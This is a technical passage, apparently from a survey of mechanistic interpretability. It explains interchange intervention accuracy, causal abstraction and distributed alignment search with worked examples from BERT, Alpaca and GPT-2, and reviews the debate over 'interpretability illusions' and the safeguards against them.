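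Scrubbing can also reject a hypothesis that the usual tests of causal abstraction accept, because it gives every path its own copy of the input. Suppose that $A$ feeds $B$ and $C$, $B$ feeds $C$ and $D$, and $C$ feeds $D$. There are three paths from $A$ to $D$, so scrubbing can combine three inputs in one run. In the original network, patching both $B$ and $C$ cuts off $A$'s influence on $D$, so $D$ can combine at most two inputs. A hypothesis that fails only on some three-way combination would therefore pass the usual tests but fail scrubbing. *Causal Abstraction* describes scrubbing in its own formal terms as a kind of ablation. It also allows patches whose values come from runs that were themselves patched. These could produce the three-way combination, so the difference comes from how researchers usually apply causal abstraction, not from the theory.

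## Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

An interchange intervention is an activation patch for which the experimenter uses a proposed algorithm to predict the result. Unlike the replacements in causal scrubbing, it may well change the network's output.

The test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which treats the algorithm and the network as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. A network's variables are its activations, and its rules come from its weights. An algorithm's variables are the quantities it computes along the way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that any algorithm can be written as a causal model. An alignment pairs each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network and specifies how to translate the part's activations into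 the variable's values.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening and translating can happen in either order. In the wording of *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), intervening on the network and then abstracting should agree with abstracting first and then performing the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. In practice, researchers usually compare only the two final outputs. Let $N$ be the network, $A$ the algorithm, and $P$ the part that the alignment pairs with the variable $V$. Write $N_{P \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the network's output on the base input $b$ when $P$ has the value it takes on the source input $s$, and $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the algorithm's output after the same swap. Over a set $D$ of input pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy is

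$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,\,s) \in D} \big[\, N_{P \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b) \,\big],$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

A network can solve a task perfectly and still score below 100% on this measure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that is right on all four possible inputs but scores 81.25%. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs to test, and the network's output is wrong on six of the resulting 32 interventions.

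### Adding three numbers

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. The proposed algorithm first computes $S = x + y$ and then outputs $S + z$. To test whether some part of the network holds $S$, an experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input (1, 2, 3). Here $S = 3$ and the output is 6.
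2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6). Here $S = 9$ and the output is 15.
3. Run it on the base input again, but set $S$ to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on the base input, patch in the part's activation from the source run, and check whether the output is 12.

Suppose the part holds only $x$, and the network adds $y$ and $z$ later. The patched output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. The part passes both halves of mutual manipulability, since its activation changes with the input and patching that activation changes the output from 6 to 9. It is a component of the addition, but it does not do what the algorithm requires of $S$.

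If all inputs are equally likely, we can also calculate how various parts would score over all possible pairs.

| What the part holds | Output in the example | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 100% |
| $x$ | 9 | 10% |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 10% |
| $x + y$, but the output does not depend on it | 6 | 6.7% |

The part that holds $x$ agrees with the algorithm only when $y$ is the same in both inputs, which is true of one pair in ten. With (4, 2, 6) as the source, for example, the algorithm and the network both output 9. The part in the last row is a sterile effect, and it scores above zero because the base and the source sometimes have the same sum. Geiger and colleagues construct a network with such a part. One hidden unit equals $x + y$ on every input, so a probe would decode the sum perfectly, but the unit's weight to the output is zero.

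A perfect score for $S$ supports only part of the hypothesis. The full algorithm also has a variable that carries $z$ forward, and Geiger and colleagues require a separate set of interventions on the part that supposedly holds it. A part that passes may also carry more information than its variable does. For example, the activation of the part tested for $S$ could also vary with $z$, as long as nothing later in the network uses the extra information.

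An interchange intervention tests whether a part makes the difference to the output that the algorithm predicts. This is a stronger test than mutual manipulability, which requires only that the part make some difference. Some of the best evidence from Othello-GPT and the IOI circuit already came from tests of this kind. In Othello-GPT, the edited board determined which moves should become legal, and in the IOI circuit, the source sentence determined which name the network should rank higher. Interchange intervention accuracy provides a general measure for such tests.

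Interchange interventions require the experimenter to have an algorithm in mind before she begins. A biologist who silences the ALML neuron, by contrast, can learn that it matters for reversing without any idea of what it computes. Low accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a part is relevant. The part that holds $x$ scores 10%, barely more than the sterile effect, although the network cannot add without it.

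The score also does not show separately how the part responded to the change of input. A patch that leaves the output unchanged is as ambiguous here as elsewhere. When the algorithm predicts no change, such a patch counts as a success even if the part does nothing.

### Natural language inference in BERT

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Their sentences came from templates, such as "every silly professor sells not every book", and an algorithm generated the correct labels. The algorithm starts with the relations between matching words in the two sentences, then combines these into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences. A version of BERT trained on this task got 88% of a difficult test set right, while an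 LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The team wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the algorithm.

They tested one step at a time. For the objects of the two sentences (for example, "odd idea" and "idea"), the variable is the relation between the two phrases, which here is that the first entails the second. Patching the part of BERT that holds this variable should replace the relation in the base example with the one in the source example and leave everything else unchanged. They tried dozens of locations for each variable, using the million ordered pairs formed from 1,000 examples, and considered only examples that the network labelled correctly.

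They reported the largest set of examples in which every patch between any two members, in either direction, gave the predicted label, rather than the average accuracy. To exclude sets in which no patch was supposed to change the label, they required at least one patch for which the algorithm predicted a new label. For the relation between the objects, the largest set contained 383 examples in BERT, at a location in the fourth layer, and seven in the LSTM. For the other words and phrases, BERT's sets ranged from 5.5% to 21.4% of the examples, and the LSTM's never exceeded 2.5%.

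The 38.3% figure is the share of examples in a set where every interchange intervention succeeds, not an interchange intervention accuracy. The set's 383 examples account for $383^2$ successful pairs, or about 15% of the million, but any number of the remaining pairs may also have succeeded. Geiger and colleagues preferred this stricter measure because the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network within such a set. However, they chose the set by its results, and requiring only one pair with a predicted change of label is a weak safeguard when there are over 100,000 pairs. The large gap between BERT and the LSTM is more convincing than the size of BERT's set.

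The team also tried 22 variants of the algorithm, making the variable depend on fewer of the four words in the two object phrases or on one additional word. All gave smaller sets, which supports the original version. But adding the noun from the premise's subject reduced the share only from 38.3% to 37.2%, so the experiment does little to establish exactly which words the variable depends on.

Probes could decode the relation between the objects at nearly every location the team considered, but the interventions succeeded at only a few. Many of the other locations fit the pattern of a sterile effect, although patching one location could also fail because another carries the same information.

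### Price comparison in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues prompted the model to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so testing on ordinary inputs could not have distinguished them.

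Interchange interventions can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. Take a base prompt that asks whether $5.00 lies between $2.00 and $6.00, and a source prompt that asks whether $3.00 lies between $4.00 and $8.00. One algorithm has a variable for whether the price exceeds the lower bound, which is true in the base and false in the source. Replacing the base value with the source value should change the answer from yes to no. Another algorithm has a variable for the interval itself. Replacing that variable changes the base question to whether $5.00 lies between $4.00 and $8.00, so the answer should still be yes.

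The parts tested were subspaces of the residual stream found by gradient descent. The baseline used random directions in place of the learned ones.

| Intermediate variables | Answer predicted in the example | Best accuracy | Accuracy with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | No | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | No, if the first variable is swapped | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
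| The midpoint of the interval | Yes | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The interval | Yes | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

An accuracy of 0.70 sounds respectable until one compares it with the baseline. The upper end of the scale needs adjusting too. The algorithms never make mistakes but Alpaca does, so its task accuracy of 0.85 roughly limits how well any of them can score. (A few patches corrected one of Alpaca's errors, which is how the first algorithm exceeded the limit.) Placing each score between its baseline and the task accuracy,

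$$\frac{\text{IIA} - \text{baseline}}{0.85 - \text{baseline}},$$

gives about 1.14 and 1.03 for the first two algorithms, but only 0.40 and 0.48 for the others. Wu and colleagues therefore had good reason to prefer the first two. These are not rivals, since the second merely makes explicit a comparison that the first leaves to its final step.

The best location was around layer 10, at a token near the end of the prompt. Accuracy dropped at the next few tokens but was high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca copies the result of the comparison to the last token before it answers. Path patching, which patches the connection between the two locations, would test this more directly.

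They then checked whether the same subspaces kept their role on new inputs. Directions learned for the interval from $5.49 to $8.49 had an accuracy of 0.94 on that interval and 0.95 on the interval from $2.51 to $5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instructions, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered the accuracy of the second algorithm only from 0.86 to 0.83. These tests matter because a flexible search can find an apparent alignment where none exists. In a network of the same design with random weights, the search reached accuracies of up to 69%, slightly above the 66% from always predicting the most common answer. The accuracy of that alignment fell to zero on the new inputs.

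Wu and colleagues also examined 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong. The second algorithm still scored 0.71. They compare this with Alpaca's task accuracy of zero on these prompts and take it as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism even when it fails. Zero is too low a baseline. A patch that did nothing would leave the wrong answer in place, and that answer would match the algorithm's prediction whenever the swap was supposed to reverse the right answer. If that happens in about half of the pairs, as the results for random directions suggest, a useless patch would already score about 0.50. The result still favours their interpretation, but less strongly than they imply.

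### What a partial accuracy means

If accuracy is 100% over all possible inputs and variables, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network, though other algorithms may be too. Researchers describe lower scores in different ways. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calls the accuracy a graded measure of faithfulness. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), a score of $\alpha$ means that the algorithm is an approximate abstraction "on average" to degree $\alpha$. This definition is precise but does not explain what the network does in the cases that fail. *PLOT* (2026) more cautiously treats even a high score as support for the alignment only on the pairs tested.

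The score also depends on how much of the answer the experimenter looks at. Suppose the network in the addition example reported only whether the total was odd or even. The part that holds $x$ would then agree with the algorithm whenever the two values of $y$ were both odd or both even, so its accuracy would rise from 10% to 50%, although its contribution to the sum had not changed. The choice of input pairs also affects the score. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how a Llama model adds, defines accuracy over a chosen dataset of pairs, and a dataset with many pairs that share a value of $y$ would raise the accuracy of the part that holds $x$.

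Even with a fixed task and dataset, quite different networks can have the same average. An accuracy of 0.86 could come from a network that follows the algorithm on 86% of its inputs and does something else on the rest, or from one that always follows it but occasionally errs in the final step. The part is a component of a mechanism that operates on only some inputs in the first network and on every input in the second.

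Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose using the results of individual patches to divide the inputs into a region where the algorithm works well and a region where it does not, then looking for what distinguishes the two. This extends the idea behind the set of 383 examples in the BERT experiment by adding a description of the set. If the failures have something in common, such as a narrow interval between the two prices, the experimenter can state the limits of the mechanism or revise the algorithm. Failures without a pattern would look more like noise, or like a hypothesis that is slightly wrong everywhere.

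### One theory for several methods

*Causal Abstraction* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) argues more broadly that activation patching, path patching, mediation analysis, causal scrubbing, ablation and several other methods all test whether some algorithm is an abstraction of the network. The methods differ in which algorithm they test and which interventions they allow.

Mediation analysis corresponds to an algorithm with three variables in a chain, in which the input affects a mediator, which affects the output. Ablation corresponds to three variables in a "collider", a graph in which two variables affect a third but not each other. Path patching uses interchange interventions whose values come from runs that already contain an interchange intervention.

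The two graphs differ in which halves of mutual manipulability they represent. The chain has one arrow into the component's variable and another out of it, so it represents both the top-down and the bottom-up half. The collider has an arrow from the component to the output but none from the input to the component, which is consistent with ablation providing no top-down evidence.

The theory also had to accommodate overlapping components. An ordinary intervention replaces the whole rule for a neuron, so it cannot isolate a quantity that many neurons share. *Causal Abstraction* therefore allows interventions that modify a rule without replacing it, provided they behave like separate interventions on separate variables. For instance, two interventions on different variables must have the same combined effect in either order. This justifies treating a direction in Alpaca's residual stream as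 a single part.

A common language makes it easier to see what each method assumes, but it does not make their results equally informative. A three-variable chain requires only that information from the input pass through some component on its way to the output, and many parts of a network would meet that requirement. The algorithm for addition also specifies what that information is, so far fewer parts could match it.

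### Computation and explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use the theory to address an older philosophical question about what it takes for a physical system to carry out a particular computation. They answer that the computation must be a causal abstraction of the system, which may first have to be redescribed with different variables, such as directions instead of neurons.

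They illustrate this with a task from research on animal cognition. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm has a variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a final step that compares them. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small hand-built network that implements it. For the first pair, with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, the network has two hidden units:

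$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1).$$

The two units are equal exactly when $x_1 = x_2$, so together, though not individually, they hold the variable for whether the first pair matches. If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1), the objects differ in both cases, and the hidden values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Patching only $h_1$ from the source into the base gives (0, 0), the state that stands for a matching pair. A test of mutual manipulability on $h_1$ would correctly show that it makes a difference, but only the algorithm shows that $h_1$ and $h_2$ should count as one component. When researchers trained a network on this task, they found no set of whole neurons that held the variables, but rotating the axes of a hidden layer was enough to reveal them.

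The hand-built network has four more hidden units in a second layer, and all of the input's influence on the output passes through them. No variable of the algorithm corresponds to these units, yet the algorithm is a perfect abstraction of the network, because an abstraction may skip intermediate steps. So parts that the alignment leaves out can still be constitutively relevant. In causal scrubbing, by contrast, replacing omitted activations that carry needed information would lower the score.

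Geiger, Harding and Icard then ask when such a component represents something. They adopt Harding's three conditions (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) and argue that a component that plays the role of the algorithm's variable meets the first two. The third is more difficult. Suppose a network follows the algorithm except on one pair of different objects, which put it into its usual state for matching objects and lead to a wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair, which requires preferring the original algorithm to a second one that has the exception written into its rule. The second algorithm fits the network perfectly, and under it there is no misrepresentation. The reason for preferring the less accurate algorithm might be that it is simpler, or that the larger system treats the answer as something to correct.

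Alpaca raises the same issue in practice. Wu and colleagues point out that an algorithm could reach 100% even for a model that makes mistakes, if the algorithm made the same mistakes. Part of the shortfall in their experiment therefore comes from comparing Alpaca with an algorithm that solves the task perfectly. Whether the algorithm should include Alpaca's mistakes depends on whether the phenomenon being explained is the model's competence at comparing prices or all of its outputs.

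Proofs show that a sufficiently complicated translation can make almost any algorithm fit a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept even such cases as implementations, since an experimenter can use the translation to control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every implementation explains much, because researchers usually want to explain more than the behaviour they have already observed. A child who can compare pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm above should also be able to compare pairs of arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, the algorithm was not a good description of her ability, however well it fitted her first answers.

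This favours alignments that also work on inputs the experimenter did not use to find them. Wu and colleagues' tests with a new interval, irrelevant text and different answer words partly meet this demand, although they all stay close to the original task. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite later research in which locating such variables helped predict how models would handle larger variations, such as a price in Turkish lira.

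## Learned subspaces and inactive directions

Wu and colleagues found their subspaces in Alpaca with a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. Earlier tests of causal abstraction tried one group of neurons after another, which is slow and fails if a network spreads a variable over many neurons that it also uses for other variables.

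Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small network that checks whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation of 20°:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2.$$

The network outputs yes if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose an experimenter proposes that $h_1$ holds $x_1$. Patching $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into the input (0, 1) should then change the output from no to yes, but the sum only reaches 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. Patching along the direction (0.94, 0.34) instead gives both units the values they have on (1, 1), so the sum is 1.88 and the output changes to yes. The part of the network that holds $x_1$ is therefore a direction that runs through both units.

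To patch a direction $v$ of length 1, an experimenter changes how far the base activation $h_b$ extends along $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\,v,$$

where $h_s$ is the activation in the source run. DAS learns which directions to patch:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number of directions $k$.
2. Take a base and a source input, and rotate the layer's activations on both.
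3. Copy the first $k$ rotated coordinates from the source to the base, undo the rotation, and let the network finish its run.
4. Compare the output with the one the algorithm predicts for the same swap. Use gradient descent to adjust the rotation, but not the network, so that the predicted output becomes more probable.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy.

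The version that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca also learns $k$, which the original method leaves to trial and error.

DAS reached 100% accuracy in the first layer of a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, while no set of whole neurons that Geiger and colleagues tried there exceeded 73%. These figures come from the pairs on which they trained the rotation. They also reached 100% for a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The variable was whether the first word entails the second. But a second search inside the learned subspace found a smaller part that held the identity of one word, with 98% accuracy. BERT had therefore stored the two words side by side, and later layers could compare them. The same check on the object-pair network scored about 50%, no better than chance,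 so that network does seem to store the relation itself.

DAS also changes how strongly a successful patch counts as evidence, because it selects the component by optimising the test that the component has to pass. A biologist, by contrast, identifies the ALML neuron by its place in the worm before testing it.

### A direction that borrows from two units

The four-unit network shows what can go wrong. Unit $s$ copies the input but has no influence on the output, while $d$ could influence the output but stays at 0, so patching either one has no effect. We can also treat the pair $(s, d)$ as a point in a plane and patch only the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$.

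The pair is (0, 0) when $x = 0$ and (1, 0) when $x = 1$. Along $v$, these points lie at 0 and $1/\sqrt{2}$. Patching from $x = 1$ into $x = 0$ gives

$$(0, 0) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0.5,\; 0.5),$$

so $d$ is now 0.5 and the output rises from 0 to 1. Patching from $x = 0$ into $x = 1$ subtracts the same vector from (1, 0). The pair becomes (0.5, −0.5), and the output falls from 1 to 0.

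This direction meets every condition of matched interlevel experiments. Its value rises from 0 to about 0.71 when the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Holding it at 0 when $x = 1$ removes the output, and raising it to 0.71 when $x = 0$ produces the output. The matching condition is also met, because real inputs produce both imposed values. In the intact network, however, the output depends on $x$ only through $a$, not through $s$ or $d$.

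The product formula for patching explains the result, since the output has a slope of $\sqrt{2}$ along $v$ and the two runs differ by $1/\sqrt{2}$:

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} = 1.$$

The slope comes entirely from $d$ and the change entirely from $s$, so the direction succeeds top-down because of one unit and bottom-up because of the other.

An optimiser will tend to find such mixtures because the effect of a direction $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha)$ in this plane is $\cos\alpha \cdot 2\sin\alpha = \sin 2\alpha$, which is largest at 45°, where the two units contribute equally. Makelov and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Testing on new inputs does not help either. If $x$ can be any number, patching $v$ from a source $x'$ into a base $x$ sets $d$ to $(x' - x)/2$, and the output becomes $x + (x' - x) = x'$ for every pair.

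Two other checks reveal the mixture. The first is to patch the whole plane. From $x = 1$ into $x = 0$, this sets the pair to (1, 0) and leaves both $d$ and the output at 0. Patching the plane patches both $v$ and the direction at right angles to it, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which has an effect of −1. The second check is to look at the pair after patching along $v$, where $d$ is 0.5 or −0.5, values that no input produces. Matching misses this because the value along $v$ does come from a real run.

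### An MLP that GPT-2 can do without

Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use the signal. But the signal can bypass this MLP through the residual stream, and Wang and colleagues found that the MLP contributes little.

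Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with the first two names reversed. A successful patch should make the network prefer the repeated name. Their main measure is the share of the logit difference that a patch removes,

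$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}},$$

which exceeds 100% when the preference is, on average, reversed.

To look for a mixture, they split each direction into two components. The MLP's 3,072 hidden activations can affect the rest of the network only through a weight matrix that maps them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the matrix's nullspace and play the role of $s$. The residual stream has no such bottleneck, so there they used the dimensions that have no effect on the name movers' queries.

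| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its nullspace part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

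The MLP behaves like the plane of $s$ and $d$. Patching along one direction has a sizeable effect, but patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. As predicted, the learned direction combines a nullspace part, of length 0.65, with a remainder, of length 0.75. Prompts with the two name orders differ clearly along the nullspace part and much less along the remainder.

The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the S-inhibition heads write to it differently for the two name orders. These measurements link the direction to the components before and after it, which a successful patch alone cannot do.

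The team tested on names, objects, places and a sentence template kept out of training, so overfitting does not explain the direction in the MLP. The restriction to one dimension does not explain it either. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP removed 62% of the logit difference, but only 17% once the team split every direction into its two parts and patched both parts separately. In the residual stream, the same procedure changed the effect little, from 190% to 200%.

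In their most informative control, Makelov and colleagues learned a direction in the activations of an MLP with random weights. They patched along this direction and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the original direction had. A direction's success is therefore weak evidence about what the MLP learned in training. The patch can work as long as the MLP receives the signal from the residual stream and can write back to it. The team expects to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, whether or not the network uses those MLPs for the task.

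They also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 40 pairs of facts from eight relations. For each pair, they learned a direction at the subject's last token to change the network's answer, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often switched the answer, but patching the whole MLP, or the direction without its nullspace part, had almost no effect.

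Makelov and colleagues connect this result to ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts. They approximated each ROME edit with an intervention on a single direction, and the two had very similar effects in layers 20 to 35. Without its nullspace part, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible gain in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore work through a pathway that the network did not use before, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had shown little effect.

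### Whether these directions are illusions

Makelov and colleagues call the directions in the MLP an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term. They regard the directions as facts about how the network's activations are arranged, and think a good method should be able to find them.

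They first argue that the nullspace test rejects a direction that everyone agrees carries the signal, the unit $a$ in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. In the order $(s, d, a)$, this unit is the direction (0, 0, 1), which is the sum of a nullspace part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching $a$ from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ raises the output to 5. Patching only the remainder raises it to 1.8, which is 20% of the full increase, so $a$ looks like an illusion too.

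However, this calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length of about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before they patch. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss, since the rescaled patch gives an output of 5. The mixed direction then also passes the test. The output is a single number, so only one direction in the layer can affect it, and the remainders of $a$ and of the mixed direction both lie along it. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than $a$ does. The nullspace test therefore can't distinguish the two in the toy network, with or without rescaling, although it is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

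Wu and colleagues are right that a large nullspace part is not a defect in itself. Earlier layers determine how activations vary with the input, and this variation can include directions that have no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues call the set of activations that real inputs can produce the data-induced submanifold. In the toy network, it is a line along which $s$ and $a$ rise together, so the network's ordinary variation includes a part that has no effect.

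Their deeper objection concerns the choice of basis. Nothing in linear algebra makes $s$ and $d$ the right axes for describing the plane. If we use $p = (s + d)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (s - d)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, then with $k = 1$ the output is

$$y = a + \sqrt{2}\,p - \sqrt{2}\,q.$$

On ordinary inputs, $p$ and $q$ both equal $x/\sqrt{2}$, so the network computes $x + x - x$. In this description no unit is inactive. The network carries three copies of its input, two of which cancel, and patching $p$ replaces one copy just as patching $a$ replaces another. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one correct causal abstraction. Interventions on the remaining hidden units can sometimes distinguish between two descriptions, but Wu and colleagues expect a complex network to have several fully correct ones.

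Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network. They give a rotation of the whole hidden layer in which the mixed direction takes the role of $a$ and the other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. They defend the word "illusion" with facts about real networks. In GPT-2 the position signal travels through the residual stream and the learned direction lies inside an MLP, so the corresponding rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components. Researchers have found that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, which is a reason to treat them separately. The alternative, that the MLP contains two strong signals that cancel, would also have to hold for nearly every MLP that lies between a sender and a receiver.

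This defence is persuasive for GPT-2, especially given the random MLP. But it relies on a judgement about what counts as a part, and the four conditions for matched interlevel experiments don't provide one. The 2021 revision dropped the requirement that $X$ be a part of $S$. That may be harmless for neurons in a worm, but in a layer with thousands of dimensions, an experimenter can choose among infinitely many directions, and some will pass the tests only because of how she chose the axes.

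Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They read the 4.2% of changed answers as a failure to find anything, because the network completes 91.6% of the prompts correctly and their own tests on Alpaca reached about 85%. They distrust the logit measure because it can show a large effect even when the prediction stays the same. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the logit difference.

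That example starts from a near tie, whereas GPT-2's average logit difference on these prompts was about 3.3. Removing 46.7% of it lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 27:1 to about 6:1. Makelov and colleagues also point out that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own. Their measure is better for detecting partial contributions. Still, a DAS user who applied Wu and colleagues' higher standard would have discarded this direction, because its accuracy was 4%.

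The two teams agree on where the position signal is in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They traced the signal mainly to that layer's attention, where a direction across all the heads reached 48%. No single head had an accuracy above zero, but leaving out heads 8.6 and 8.10, both S-inhibition heads in the published circuit, lowered accuracy the most.

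Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This can support only an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and many directions could satisfy that. A direction for a landmark's location should work for landmarks outside the training set, and these directions probably would not. The experiment still shows that a patch can succeed at a place where the network doesn't store the fact, but it does not show that DAS would mislead someone who trained it on many facts and tested it on others.

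### Safeguards

Testing on new inputs is now common practice. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), for example, scores its alignments on interventions held out from training. This guards against overfitting, which can be serious. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on prompts with only two names, its effect was much larger on those prompts than on others. But the toy network shows that a mixed direction can work on every input, so other controls are also necessary.

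One control is to run the search on random weights, where there is no learned algorithm to find. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to randomly weighted networks that judged pairs of objects at chance level. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input. A large layer has so many directions that some will do what the algorithm predicts. Experimenters should therefore compare their results with those from a random network of the same size. Preferably, they should randomise only the layer being studied, as Makelov and colleagues did, so that the rest of the network can still do the task.

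Comparing the direction with its whole layer also takes little compute, but this check works only if the real carrier lies outside that layer. Patching the plane of $s$ and $d$ exposes the mixture because the plane excludes $a$. Patching $a$, $s$ and $d$ together would change the output from 0 to 1, as the mixed direction does, so the comparison would not reveal the mixture. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because every signal at that position passes through it, and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it.

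Standard benchmarks do not test for mixtures directly. In the causal-variable track of *MIB*, entrants submit a location and a way of translating its activations into features. The benchmark intervenes on the feature for a given concept and, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, measures whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A mixed direction that worked on new inputs would therefore score well. DAS did best when the benchmark appeared, but it has an advantage because it trains on the kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe activations as combinations of a few patterns without being told what to look for, did no better than single neurons. In the 2025 competition, nonlinear methods improved substantially on earlier results, though greater flexibility also makes it easier to fit an algorithm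 that the network does not use.

A more direct safeguard is to check whether the patched activations resemble ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape of the natural range, patching single coordinates will eventually produce activations outside it. Suppose that ordinary activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around zero. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, $1.41\,r$ from its centre. Only a box whose sides are parallel to the axes avoids the problem. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, including the version of DAS that Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca. In each case, the difference between patched and natural activations was larger than the difference between two samples of natural activations.

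A departure from the natural range does not by itself discredit a patch. Interchange interventions stay on the data-induced submanifold by construction only when the experimenter patches the entire layer, although Wu and colleagues make this claim without that condition. Patching $a$ alone creates a mismatch with $s$ that no input produces, yet $a$ is the right component. Grant and colleagues count a departure as harmless if it lies in the behavioural null-space, the set of changes that do not affect the output on any of the inputs considered. The mismatch between $s$ and $a$ lies in this null-space, but the departure in $d$ after the mixed patch does not, since correcting $d$ to 0 returns the output to 0. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because one that leaves the final output unchanged can still change an intermediate layer and mislead a researcher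 studying what that layer does.

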